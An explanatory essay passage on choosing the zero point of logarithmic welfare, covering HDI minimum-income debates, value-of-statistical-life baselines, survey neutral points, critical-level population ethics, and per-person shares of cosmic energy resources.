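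Sudhir Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, blames the multiplication of scores. Until 2010, UNDP took an ordinary average of the three scores, and Anand wants it to do so again. He writes that the multiplied index is "extremely sensitive" to the minimums, while an average is not. In one of his examples, a country scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for education and 0 for income. Raising the health score to 0.8 lifts the average from 0.3 to 0.4, but the product stays at zero.

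The difference is between adding and multiplying on an interval scale. Adding a constant to every country's income score raises every average equally and leaves the order unchanged. UNDP's formula complicates this slightly because it scales the score from 0 to 1 between the minimum and the maximum. Raising the minimum from $100 to $300 shortens that range and makes a doubling of income count for 20% more, relative to health and education. Some ranks could therefore still change under an average of the three. But they would change because of the weight of income relative to health, which also depends on the maximum. Health would count as much in a country with income close to the minimum as in any other.

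### What a year of life costs

This exchange rate was disputed. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) used the 2010 index to calculate how much extra annual income per person would keep a country's score unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. That is more than 17,000 times as much, although the richest country's income was only 460 times Zimbabwe's.

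The formula shows where the 51 cents come from. In a product, only proportional changes matter. One more year raises the health score by a fraction 1/(L − 20), where L is life expectancy and 20 is its minimum. One more dollar raises the income score by a fraction 1/(Y × ln(Y/m)), where m is the minimum income and ln the natural logarithm. The price of a year is the first fraction divided by the second:

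Y × ln(Y/m) / (L − 20).

Zimbabwe's income was $176 and the minimum was $163, so ln(Y/m) was only 0.08. With a minimum of $100, it would have been 0.57, and the implied value of a year of life would have been nearly $4 instead of 51 cents. In a country with $80,000 per person, the same change would have raised the value by only 8%. Even $4 is very low for a year of life. Ravallion attributes the fall in the value of longevity mainly to the switch from averaging the scores to multiplying them, but agrees that other minimums and maximums would have softened it. Averaging with the same limits would have valued a year of life at about a tenth of income in every country, or about $18 in Zimbabwe.

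The income score also kept Zimbabwe at the bottom of the table, with an index of 0.14 compared with 0.24 for the next country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anand quotes Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe could catch up through health alone only if its life expectancy were 154 years. Lowering the minimum income to $100 would have raised Zimbabwe's index to about 0.27, though it would have raised Congo's too.

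Francisco Rodríguez replied on behalf of the UN office that produces the index in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the index measures capabilities, the conditions people have for developing meaningful life plans. It is not a utility function or a measure of social welfare, so the 51 cents are not the value of a year of life. Income expands capabilities a lot when people lack food and shelter, and very little when they are rich, so a dollar should count for far more in a poor country. He also defended multiplication, because a country whose health has collapsed ought to give more weight to improving it, and a simple average doesn't allow for that.

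In a further reply, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) pointed out that every composite index has a rate of exchange between its parts, whatever its makers call it. He agreed that the old average had treated the three scores too much like substitutes, but proposed another index that avoids this without giving a year of life such a low value in poor countries. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano, 2017) finds that Ravallion's preferred index has more sensible exchange rates, but UNDP's produces more sensible rankings.

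Rodríguez is right that an index of capabilities need not measure welfare, but the baseline problem remains. If the logarithm of income stands for capabilities, multiplying it by health requires a level of income at which those capabilities are zero. He also reports that Africa's average index was 62.3% of the world's, compared with 64.1% under the old formula. Both figures are ratios of levels, so they also depend on the minimums being real zeros.

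UNDP justifies its minimum income on the grounds that very poor economies have much subsistence and other non-market production, which official data leave out. People with a recorded income of $100 therefore live on more than that. This is a good reason for a low minimum, but as Kula and colleagues observe, it does not favour $100 over $90 or $50. They also cite three estimates of the lowest income on which people can survive, from $446 to $604 in 2008 dollars, all well above Zimbabwe's recorded income. With a minimum of $604, the Central African Republic's income score would have been negative in 2016, so a rise in life expectancy would have lowered the country's index.

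## Where should zero welfare be placed?

UNDP chose the minimum income in its index by judgement, whereas economists who study health and safety estimate a baseline from people's behaviour. If death counts as zero welfare, they can infer how far above zero people consider their lives to be from how much they will pay to avoid a small risk of dying.

### Zero as death

Most of the evidence comes from wages. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) gives the example of workers who want an extra $500 a year to accept an additional one-in-10,000 risk of a fatal accident. Among 10,000 such workers, the employer pays $5 million more in wages and about one more person dies, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. This figure scales up the rate at which each worker exchanges a little money for a little risk, and does not mean that any of them agreed to die for $5 million.

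To get from this rate to a baseline, consider a single year. A person consumes c a year, which gives welfare u(c), and death gives zero. There is a small probability p that they will lose the year, and they can pay x to remove the risk. The most they would pay satisfies

u(c − x) = (1 − p) × u(c).

The left side is the welfare of a safe year with less money, and the right side is the expected welfare of a risky year. When x is small, the left side is approximately u(c) − x × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare that one more dollar adds. Solving for x gives

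x = p × u(c)/u′(c).

The person therefore acts as if a whole year of life were worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. With logarithmic utility, u(c) is ln(c/b) and u′(c) is 1/c, so

value of a year of life = c × ln(c/b).

(Base-10 logarithms give the same answer, because the factor of 2.303 cancels.) If v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, then v = ln(c/b), and the baseline is

b = c × e⁻ᵛ.

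In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) puts a value on a year of life in the United States to weigh faster economic growth against a risk of human extinction. He values a statistical life at about $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 a year. Annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. With v = 6, the baseline is $40,000 × e⁻⁶, or about $99 a year. An American with average consumption is then 2.6 welfare units above death.

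The $99 baseline is sensitive to v, because v is in the exponent. The exact ratio of $250,000 to $40,000 is 6.25, and using 6.25 instead of 6 lowers the baseline to $77. Larger changes in v affect the baseline drastically and the resulting advice more mildly. The last column of the table below gives the largest risk of immediate death that a person on $40,000 should accept to double their consumption for the rest of their life.

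| Value of a life-year as a multiple of consumption | Baseline | Welfare units at $40,000 | Acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about $2,000 | 1.3 | 19% |
| 6 | $99 | 2.6 | 10% |
| 12 | 25 cents | 5.2 | 5% |

From the top row to the bottom, the baseline falls by a factor of about 8,000, but the number of welfare units only quadruples and the acceptable risk falls to a little under a third. In logarithmic welfare, the baseline's dollar figure therefore matters much less than how many factors of ten separate it from the present level. Even the middle row may allow more risk than many people would take. If so, either they value a year of life at more than six times consumption, or a doubling adds less welfare than the logarithm implies.

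The estimate of v could easily be off by a factor of two. *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity* (Córdoba and Ripoll, 2013) cites a range of $4 million to $9 million for the value of a statistical life in the United States. The estimate also depends on discounting. Jones divides $10 million by 40 years, which gives every future year the same weight. If people discount future years by 3% annually, the 40 years count for only about 23, a year of life is worth around $430,000, and the baseline drops below one dollar a year.

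The calculation also extrapolates a long way. Americans' wages can be used to estimate u(c)/u′(c) only at the incomes Americans have, so the zero point depends on the curve assumed for lower incomes. A curve with a relative risk aversion of 2, fitted to the same ratio of six, would put zero at a seventh of present consumption, or $5,700 a year. The $99 is best understood as the constant that makes a logarithm fit the risks Americans take, and it is poor evidence that anyone would rather die than live on less.

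### A zero of 10⁻⁸³ dollars

A mistake in the inputs can produce a much stranger baseline. Suppose someone values a statistical life at $10 million and enters a person's savings, say $50,000, as c. The ratio v is then 200, and the baseline is $50,000 × e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁸³ dollars. If the life is valued at $100 million, v is 2,000 and the baseline is about 10⁻⁸⁶⁴ dollars. To choose between the two valuations, someone would then have to judge which of these sums seemed as bad as death, which no one can do.

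The error is to compare the value of a whole life with a sum that would last a year or two. It should be compared with lifetime consumption. If that is $5 million, v is 2 and death is equivalent to living on about $677,000 over a lifetime, which is at least an intelligible amount. Valuing a life at $100 million would still put that total at about one cent, but $100 million is far above the usual estimates.

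Yearly and lifetime figures give the same result if consumption and the baseline cover the same period. Forty years at $40,000 is $1.6 million, so $10 million is 6.25 times lifetime consumption, just as $250,000 is 6.25 times a year's consumption. The lifetime baseline is about $3,100, or $77 a year.

### Why the constant cannot be left out

Economists can ignore the constant in a utility function when they study saving or insurance. In *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, Rosen (1988) explained why the constant matters for risks to life. He gave death a fixed utility M and subtracted M from the utility of both the living and the dead, which sets death at zero without changing any choice. After the subtraction, u(c) is the difference in utility between being alive with consumption c and being dead. Rosen argued that only this difference affects what people will pay for safety.

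If someone writes utility as ln c and sets death at zero, one unit of their money again becomes the baseline. A year of life on $40,000 is worth $424,000 if they measure c in dollars, but $148,000 if they measure it in thousands of dollars.

Rosen also found that a baseline above $0 has an odd consequence for people only slightly above it. Suppose the members of a group have equal wealth and no earnings, and have agreed that survivors will share whatever the dead leave. Each has $2,000 a year and the baseline is $1,000, so each has 0.301 welfare units if all survive. If a random 26% of them died, the survivors would have $2,718 and 0.434 units each, so everyone's expected welfare before the draw would be 0.320. They should therefore pay to make their lives more dangerous, although they all prefer being alive to being dead.

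With logarithmic welfare, this happens whenever consumption is below 2.718 times the baseline, the same level at which a total utilitarian stops adding people. The paradox is weaker than it looks for workers, because their earnings end when they die and survivors cannot inherit them. But it shows that small positive welfare levels near a baseline need careful handling.

### Published baselines

In a leading study of the value of longevity, Murphy and Topel express the baseline as the fraction of their current living standard below which people would rather be dead. They write that they "know of no formal evidence on this", and assume a tenth for a 50-year-old because comparisons between countries and periods suggest that the fraction is quite small. They also report how much this guess affects their results.

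Their example is a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000 and whose living standard, with his leisure valued at his wage, comes to $120,000 a year. Under logarithmic utility, a year of his life is worth $193,000 if the threshold is a fifth of that standard, $276,000 if it is a tenth and $360,000 if it is a twentieth. Each halving of the threshold adds the same $83,000 or so, as the formula c × ln(c/b) requires. (Murphy and Topel's preferred curve has slightly steeper diminishing returns and gives $373,000 with a threshold of a tenth.)

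On this measure, the man is only one welfare unit above death, compared with 2.6 for Jones's average American. Part of the gap comes from how consumption is defined. If including leisure doubled the average American's consumption from $40,000 to $80,000, a year of life worth $250,000 would be about three times consumption, and the baseline would be about 4% of consumption, compared with 0.2% when only purchases count. A threshold that includes leisure can't be converted directly into an income, because someone reduced to a few per cent of their living standard might have lost their purchases, their free time or both.

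A baseline of this kind can have disturbing implications for very poor people. *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality* (Becker, Philipson and Soares, 2003) added gains in life expectancy to gains in income for 49 countries. According to Córdoba and Ripoll, its calibration put the level at which life has no value slightly below a dollar a day. They object that over a billion people would then be better off dead.

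The consequences for policy would be serious. Life expectancy in Rwanda rose by 16 years between 1990 and 2005, as the country recovered from war, and income per person also rose. Yet Rwandans' welfare fell in the standard model that Córdoba and Ripoll calibrate to American values of life, because the model assigns negative value to the additional years.

Their main evidence that poor people value their lives comes from Indian manufacturing workers, who earned $778 a year on average in 1990 (in dollars of the year 2000). Estimates of the value of a statistical life for these workers start at around $1 million and reach $4 million after a correction for the fact that workers choose their jobs. Jones's baseline of $99 implies a far lower figure. It makes a year of life on $778 worth about $1,600, and 40 such years worth about $64,000. To get $1 million from 40 years, the baseline would have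 to be about a hundred-billionth of a dollar. (These comparisons ignore inflation between the two sets of dollars, which is much too small to close the gap.)

So no single logarithm with a sensible zero fits both the American and the Indian figures. The Indian estimates are shaky, as a fourfold correction suggests, and factory workers are not the poorest people in India. But the mismatch is still large enough to count against using rich people's choices to infer the consumption level at which poor people's lives stop being worth living. Córdoba and Ripoll respond by replacing standard expected utility with a model that separates aversion to a risk of death from aversion to uneven consumption over time. This allows them to set minimum consumption at zero, so that life is worth living in every country in their model.

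### A test against American history

If death is the zero, it should be possible to say how much better off people are than their grandparents in proportional terms, and to check the answer against behaviour. Trammell makes this check for the United States in *Utility Growth and the VSL* (value of a statistical life). The value of a life-year is u/u′, where u is utility and u′ is the welfare from one more dollar, so utility equals the value of a life-year multiplied by u′. Researchers can estimate the value of life from wages at different dates, and Trammell uses interest rates to track u′.

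People who are content with how much they save must value a dollar now as much as what it will grow to later. If a dollar grows to $20 and they don't discount future welfare, a dollar at the later date must add a twentieth as much welfare as a dollar now. If they do discount future welfare, the later dollar must add more than a twentieth as much, because the return also has to make up for their impatience. This method doesn't require a measure of inflation or an assumption about the overall shape of the utility curve.

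From 1940 to 2024, a dollar held in three-month Treasury bills grew to $19.65. Trammell's estimates of the value of life rose about 131-fold over the same period. Without discounting, the utility of a life in 2024 was therefore 6.66 times its 1940 level (131/19.65). With a discount rate of 2% a year, it was 36.45 times its 1940 level.

Trammell compares these results with the utility function log(c/1000), in which life is worth living above $1,000 of consumption a year in 2025 dollars, around the global poverty line. With this function and official figures for real consumption, American utility per year grew only 1.89-fold. He deliberately chose a high baseline, because utility grows by a larger proportion when it starts closer to zero. With a baseline of $99, utility would have grown about 1.4-fold.

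Raising the baseline can't plausibly close the gap. For logarithmic utility to grow 6.66-fold, zero welfare would have to be at roughly 70% of what the average American consumed in 1940, and for it to grow 36.45-fold, at about 95%. Either baseline would imply that an ordinary American life in 1940 was barely worth living, which hardly anyone believes.

Some of the gap may be an artefact of how the values of life were estimated. The official 2024 value, $13.7 million, covers people of all ages and comes from different methods than the 1940 figure, which covers men aged 18 to 30. Trammell doubts that much can be learned from combining the two. He also compares the utility of a whole life in one case with the utility of a year in the other, though he expects this to make little difference. The evidence for 1940 to 1980 is more consistent because the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn used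 one method throughout to estimate the value of young men's lives. Even without discounting, the utility of a life more than tripled between 1950 and 1980, compared with the 29% growth calculated from the consumption figures.

Trammell thinks that at least one of five explanations must be true, and he becomes slightly more confident in all of them:

- Utility really did grow much faster than economists usually assume, perhaps because new products gave people better things to spend money on.
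- The value of a statistical life rose more slowly than the estimates indicate.
- People came to regard death as worse, for example because fewer of them believed in heaven.
- People came to think that dangerous jobs were riskier than they had previously thought, so they demanded more money for the same actual risk.
- Marginal utility fell faster than savers expected, perhaps because they were saving against disasters that never came.

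Two of these explanations suggest that a baseline inferred from the risks people take today may not hold for people in very different circumstances. If attitudes to death changed, the zero moved while the quality of life stayed the same. If new products were responsible, the whole curve moved, since a given real income in 2024 buys things that no income could buy in 1940. The other explanations leave more room for a fixed baseline, but they mean that economists have misread the wages or interest rates from which they would infer it.

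### Zero as a neutral life

Another approach is to ask people where life stops being good. Many surveys ask respondents to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The neutral point is the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Researchers need it to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that improve them, because the value of an extra year lived at 7 depends on how far 7 is from the neutral point.

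*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026), the newest overview, collects eight estimates from five research projects, several of them unpublished.

| What respondents judged | Sample | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 70 people, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| The point at which life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
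| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| The point at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| The minimum acceptable for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

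The estimates average 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. Questions about death and whether life is worth living give estimates between 0.56 and 2.54, while questions about satisfaction and what is acceptable give estimates above 5. Neither average is a good estimate, because both fall in the gap between these two groups. Weighting by sample size doesn't help much, since nearly nine tenths of the weight goes to the survey in Brazil, China and the UK.

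The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares charities by their effects on wellbeing, ran the pilot survey that produced both 1.26 and 5.30. Its researchers say the findings indicate whether such a survey is feasible but are not definitive. Both figures use the same scale, so the four-point difference suggests that many people would want to stay alive even if they were quite dissatisfied with their lives.

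The choice of neutral point can greatly change the estimated value of saving a life. Dupret and Plant consider someone whose life a programme saves and who then lives another 30 years with a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10. If the neutral point is 5, the programme adds 2 points a year, or 60 in total. If the neutral point is 2, it adds 5 points a year, or 150 in total. A programme that raises 30 people's satisfaction from 6 to 7 for a year adds 30 points with either neutral point.

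If the neutral point is 5, living longer would be bad for the many people who rate their lives below 5. If it is 0, no life on the scale could be bad, even one of constant agony. Numbers in between avoid both problems, but Dupret and Plant say that choosing any particular one is arguably ad hoc.

They suggest that the answer depends on what welfare is. If welfare is happiness, the neutral point should be where a person is neither happy nor unhappy, which is plausibly the middle of a happiness scale. If welfare is a person's own judgement of their life, it may be up to each person to decide where their life stops being worth continuing. The same life could score 2 for life satisfaction and 5 for happiness, since someone might expect to be about as happy as unhappy but judge that their life as a whole is going badly.

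If individuals set their own neutral points, researchers should ask people about their own lives. In 2022, the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, asked respondents at what score they would rate their life as "not worth living". Researchers can use such answers to compare each person's satisfaction with that person's own threshold, instead of applying one threshold to everyone.

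Converting a neutral point into a baseline for resources also requires knowing how fast satisfaction rises with income. Suppose, for illustration, that a person on $40,000 a year rates their life at 7 and that each tenfold rise in income adds two points. A neutral point of 5 is then one welfare unit below their current level, at $4,000 a year. A neutral point of 2 is two and a half units below, at about $126, close to the figure from Jones's calibration. But if each tenfold rise adds only one point, a neutral point of 2 is five units below, at 40 cents a year. Income would then affect satisfaction so little that poverty alone could hardly make a life bad, and an income baseline would be an unhelpful way to express what does make a life bad.

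A single person can also value death and a neutral life differently. A worker whose own life contains little welfare might still pay a lot for safety because they have children to support or fear the process of dying. Murphy and Topel note that a person may also want to survive a year of negative welfare to reach better years afterwards. Willingness to pay for survival therefore reflects more than the quality of the present year, and a baseline inferred from it will often be lower than the level at which a year is neutral in itself.

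### The zero for starting a life

In population ethics, which concerns choices that affect who will exist, a further threshold is the critical level. This is the lifetime welfare a new person must have for their existence to make the world better. The philosopher John Broome has written about such a threshold at length, and the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson worked out a formal theory of it. If person i has lifetime welfare wᵢ and the critical level is α, the value of a population is the sum of

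wᵢ − α

over everyone who ever lives. Lifetime welfare is still zero for a life that is neutral for the person living it. When α is also zero, the formula is ordinary total utilitarianism.

Philosophers introduced positive critical levels largely to avoid the repugnant conclusion of total utilitarianism, that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than any given population of very happy people. If the critical level α is positive, lives barely above zero subtract from the total, so adding more of them makes the outcome worse.

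Suppose the critical level α is 1. Adding a hundred people with a welfare of 0.5 each changes the total by −50, while adding ten people with a welfare of −3 each changes it by −40. On this view, it is therefore better to create ten people whose lives are bad than a hundred whose lives are worth living. Defenders of a critical level have to accept results like this, and defenders of total utilitarianism have to accept the repugnant conclusion, so neither result settles the matter by itself.

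With logarithmic welfare, a critical level acts like a higher baseline for people who do not yet exist. If all lives are equally long and the critical level is one unit per year lived, adding a person counts as an improvement only if that person has more than ten times the baseline. In the earlier example, with $1 million a year to divide and a baseline of $1,000, the best population falls from about 368 people to about 37, who have $27,183 each.

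The analogy fails for people who are already alive. Suppose a new life must contain at least 40 unit-years of welfare to improve the world, with a baseline of $1,000. A person who lives 80 years then needs an average of half a unit a year, which takes about $3,160 a year. Once this person exists, another year on $2,000 adds 0.30 unit-years to the total, because the 40 are subtracted only once for the whole life. If a planner instead subtracted half a unit for every year, the extra year would count as a loss of 0.20 unit-years, and the planner would prefer that the person die sooner.

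There are also ordinary reasons to treat the two decisions differently. Death ends a person's plans and relationships, but nobody loses anything by not being conceived. So one can consistently think that a hard life is well worth continuing and that parents who could foresee it would have had no reason to start it. Others think that any life worth continuing is also worth starting. In the survey across Brazil, China and the UK, the neutral point was 2.39 when policies saved people from dying and 2.54 when they saved people from non-existence. One would expect a difference in this direction if a life has to be better to be worth starting than to be worth continuing, but it is tiny compared with the differences that the wording of such questions can produce.

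### Matching the zero to the choice

A baseline derived from wages and job risks suits decisions in which people like those workers trade money against their own survival. Governments use the value of a statistical life this way when they decide how much to spend on safer roads, and it is right for that value to include people's fear of death and concern for their children. But the baseline is badly suited to deciding how many people should exist. A total utilitarian who adopted the $99 figure would keep adding people to share a fixed total income until each had only $269 a year. That result would depend on how much extra pay Americans earning $40,000 require to take dangerous jobs.

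A neutral life is the right zero when the question is whether additional years are good for someone, for example when a charity is choosing between preventing malaria deaths and treating depression. The zero should be set on the same measure of welfare as the benefits, since the neutral point for happiness may be several points away from the neutral point for life satisfaction. A critical level is needed only when a choice changes how many people will ever live.

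When people want to know only how much they stand to gain, their present standard of living is a reasonable zero, like the starting fortune in Bernoulli's formula. But this zero gives no value to staying alive. It would suit humans deciding whether to accept a share of cosmic resources if refusing left them living as they do today. If refusing risked extinction, they would have to set zero at death.

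## How many welfare units separate subsistence, affluence, a tiny share and the whole?

This section measures resources in watts (W) per person, with everything split equally among 8 billion people. Money is ill-suited to comparing a poor person's income with a galaxy, because galaxies have no price, but energy works at every scale, from a person's meals to the light of billions of galaxies. Metabolism, the power a human body runs on, is a convenient baseline.

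A human body that burns a little over 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on 100 W. Americans each use energy at a rate of roughly 10,000 W, including the fuel burned for them in power stations and factories. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ W, according to Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord calculates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, the Earth receives 2 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight, and all the galaxies that humans could ever affect shine with about 4 × 10⁴⁶ W.

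| Resources, shared equally | Watts per person | Welfare units above metabolism | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's metabolism | 100 | 0 | calories eaten per day |
| World energy use today | 1,500 | 1.2 | Ord |
| Affluence | 10,000 | 2.0 | American energy use, rounded |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 5.4 | Ord |
| The Sun's whole output | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 14.7 | Armstrong and Sandberg |
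| A billionth of all reachable starlight | 5 × 10²⁷ | 25.7 | Ord |
| A ten-thousandth of it | 5 × 10³² | 30.7 | Ord |
| The whole | 5 × 10³⁶ | 34.7 | Ord |

An equal share of the Sun's output would give each person about 4,000 times the power that all of humanity uses now. A billionth of the reachable starlight would give each person the output of about 12 Suns. A ten-thousandth, the human share under Shulman and Bostrom's policy C, would give each person the output of more than a million Suns. If the Sun were the whole endowment, a ten-thousandth of it would put people 10.7 units above metabolism.

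Whatever the baseline, affluence is 2 units above subsistence, and the whole is 4 units above a ten-thousandth of it and 9 units above a billionth. Giving up 99.99% of everything therefore lowers each person's welfare by twice as much as falling from American energy use to bare metabolism. The 4 and the 9 are exact, but the 28.7 units between affluence and a ten-thousandth depend on estimates from astronomy.

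The 2 is a rough figure. People at subsistence also cook, and a kilogram of firewood a day adds nearly 200 W to the 100 W from food, which would put them about 1.5 units below affluence. Many Europeans live well on 5,000 W or less, which reduces the gap by another 0.3. In Jones's calibration, which uses dollars, the average American was 2.6 units above the income Jones treats as equivalent to death, so money and energy at least give distances of a similar size.

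### Where the figure for the whole comes from

In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of space is speeding up, so light leaving the Earth today would never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything inside this limit the affectable universe. The limit corresponds to a redshift of about 1.8, a measure of how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way here. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same redshift, and *A Map of the Universe*, an older survey of cosmic distances, gives 1.69.

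To estimate the light inside this sphere, Ord takes the Milky Way to be as bright as 100 billion Suns, and the affectable universe to be about a billion times as bright as the Milky Way. A billionth of the whole is therefore about the light of the Milky Way. The sphere contains several billion galaxies or more, but most are much dimmer than ours. Forethought's bargain, in which people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way, belongs in the row at 25.7 units.

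Astronomers have also measured the light directly, without counting galaxies. *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2015), which analysed light from about 221,000 galaxies, found that the universe now generates about 1.5 × 10³⁵ W in each cubic megaparsec (a cube 3.26 million light years on a side). Ord's sphere contains about 5.4 × 10¹¹ of these cubes, so its total output is about 8 × 10⁴⁶ W. That is twice his figure and would raise each of the last three rows by 0.3 units.

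Counting stars is less reliable. The essay *If the stars were given out today* multiplies Ord's 20 billion galaxies by 100 billion stars each and gets 2 × 10²¹ stars. If they all shone like the Sun, each living person's share would be 10³⁸ W, or 36 units. This is too high, because most stars are much dimmer than the Sun and most galaxies are much smaller than the Milky Way. Published star counts also vary, from 4 × 10²⁰ in Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* to 10²³ at the top of Ord's range, a spread of 2.4 units.

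The same essay shows how much people's shares depend on splitting the stars equally. If the stars are instead divided in proportion to present wealth, the average person with less than $10,000 gets about 3 billion and the average dollar millionaire gets about 8 trillion. These shares are 3.4 units apart, almost as far as a ten-thousandth is from the whole.

### Why some count 4 billion galaxies and others 20 billion

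Armstrong and Sandberg count about 4 billion reachable galaxies, while Ord calculates 17.5 billion and rounds to 20 billion because the number is so uncertain. The two estimates make different assumptions about the travellers and define a galaxy differently.

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes leave at 99% of the speed of light and then coast. The expansion of space slows them, so they can only reach galaxies that are now within about 13.3 billion light years. Ord's limit is for light, which doesn't slow down, and the sphere it encloses has about 1.9 times the volume of the one the probes can reach.

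Ord also counts a little over twice as many galaxies in a given volume as Armstrong and Sandberg do. They include only "bright" galaxies, and assume there are 170 billion of them in the observable universe, the same number as in *A Map of the Universe*. Ord takes his density from *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8* (2016), which includes galaxies with as little as a million times the Sun's mass in stars, most of them too faint for present telescopes. That paper is also the source of the often-quoted figure of two trillion galaxies in the observable universe. Ord counts only 400 billion there, because the two trillion includes distant galaxies as they were billions of years ago, and many have merged since.

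Counting 20 billion galaxies instead of 4 billion multiplies the endowment by at most five, which adds at most 0.7 units, the logarithm of five. If Ord's total were five times too high, the last three rows of the table would read 25.0, 30.0 and 34.0. The true effect is smaller, since the extra galaxies in his count are mostly faint and add little light. Ord estimates that a civilisation that waited ten billion years before setting out would lose about 80% of the galaxies it could have reached, which would also lower the total by 0.7 units.

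The speed of travel matters more than the definition of a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes reach only 116 million galaxies if they leave at half the speed of light, which is about 1.6 units less than at 99%. Ships could go further by speeding up again at each stop. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) shows that the distance a ship eventually covers at a constant speed is proportional to that speed, so at half the speed of light it gets half as far as light would. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so at a tenth of the speed of light, even ships that keep up their speed would reach only a thousandth of the matter that light could reach, a loss of 3 units.

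A more cautious definition of the endowment lowers the figures further. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted only the roughly 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own. He thought this was enough to make his point, and that with a larger region it would be harder to rule out that another civilisation had already colonised parts of it. Even if all those stars were as bright as the Sun, the whole would be 27.7 units above metabolism, seven fewer than with Ord's endowment.

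None of this affects the 4 units between a ten-thousandth and the whole, provided the whole has a definite size. That depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. *A New Window on Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) reports that recent galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, combined with the afterglow of the Big Bang, differ from the standard model at 3.1 sigma, which is suggestive but short of the 5 sigma physicists usually require for a discovery. If the expansion eventually stopped accelerating for good, light from the Earth could keep reaching new galaxies for ever, and a ten-thousandth of everything reachable would no longer be a fixed amount.

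### Counting a stock of energy instead of a flow

Watts measure a flow, the rate at which energy arrives. One can also treat the energy stored in the stars as a stock that people can use only once, and compare it with the energy a body uses in a lifetime.

Ord puts the total energy of the affectable universe, with matter converted by E = mc², at around 10⁷⁰ joules. Most of this is dark energy, which nobody knows how to use. Stars account for about 0.2%. Estimates range from 0.17% in *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2017), through 0.21% in *The baryon census and the mass-density of stars* (2024), to 0.24% in *The Cosmic Energy Inventory*, which includes dead stars. This range spans less than 0.2 welfare units. At 0.2%, the stars contain 2 × 10⁶⁷ joules, or 2.5 × 10⁵⁷ for each of 8 billion people. A body that runs on 100 W for 80 years uses 2.5 × 10¹¹ joules.

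| Resources, shared equally | Joules per person | Welfare units above one lifetime's metabolism |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime's metabolism | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 0 |
| 80 years of affluence | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 2 |
| A billionth of the energy in reachable stars | 2.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 37 |
| A ten-thousandth of it | 2.5 × 10⁵³ | 42 |
| The whole | 2.5 × 10⁵⁷ | 46 |

The whole is now 46 units above subsistence instead of 34.7. The extra 11.3 units come from time, because the stars would need about 16 trillion years, or 200 billion human lifetimes, to radiate away all the energy in their mass at their present brightness. The gaps of 2, 4 and 9 units are unchanged.

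The figure of 46 is generous because it is based on people turning entire stars into usable energy. Ord notes that stars will release less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so people who could collect only starlight would be at least 3 units lower in each of the last three rows. If they instead dropped the matter into black holes, it would give off 5.7% of its mass as light while spiralling in, and they would be only 1.2 units lower.

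Minds that run on computers might get much more computation from the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool, because the least energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature. In 500 billion years, the radiation that fills space will be about a trillionth as warm as it is today, so a joule could in principle power a trillion times as much computation. That would add 12 units to the last three rows. Ord treats this as an upper limit, because hardware may not work at such temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned the whole approach.

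### What each measure assumes about welfare

The flow measure bases welfare on the power a person has at a given moment. It suits people who would use a larger share to live more lavishly, or to think faster, within a life of fixed length. It ignores how long the power lasts, so 10,000 W for 80 years scores the same as 10,000 W for 80 million. Its cosmic rows also describe a moment that will never arrive, because reaching half the galaxies would take 30 billion years even at the speed of light, and they are already fading. The 2015 GAMA paper found that the universe's energy output per cubic megaparsec had fallen by 40% in 2.3 billion years.

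The stock measure is the logarithm of all the energy a person uses over their lifetime. Living a million times as long at the same power is therefore worth six units, the same as living an ordinary lifespan with a million times the power. This is an odd way to value time. The earlier calculations that multiplied welfare by years of life gave each year at a given standard of living the same value, however many came before it.

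Bostrom conceded that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means, but he saw no clear reason why the returns from greater mental powers or an indefinitely longer subjective life should diminish so sharply.

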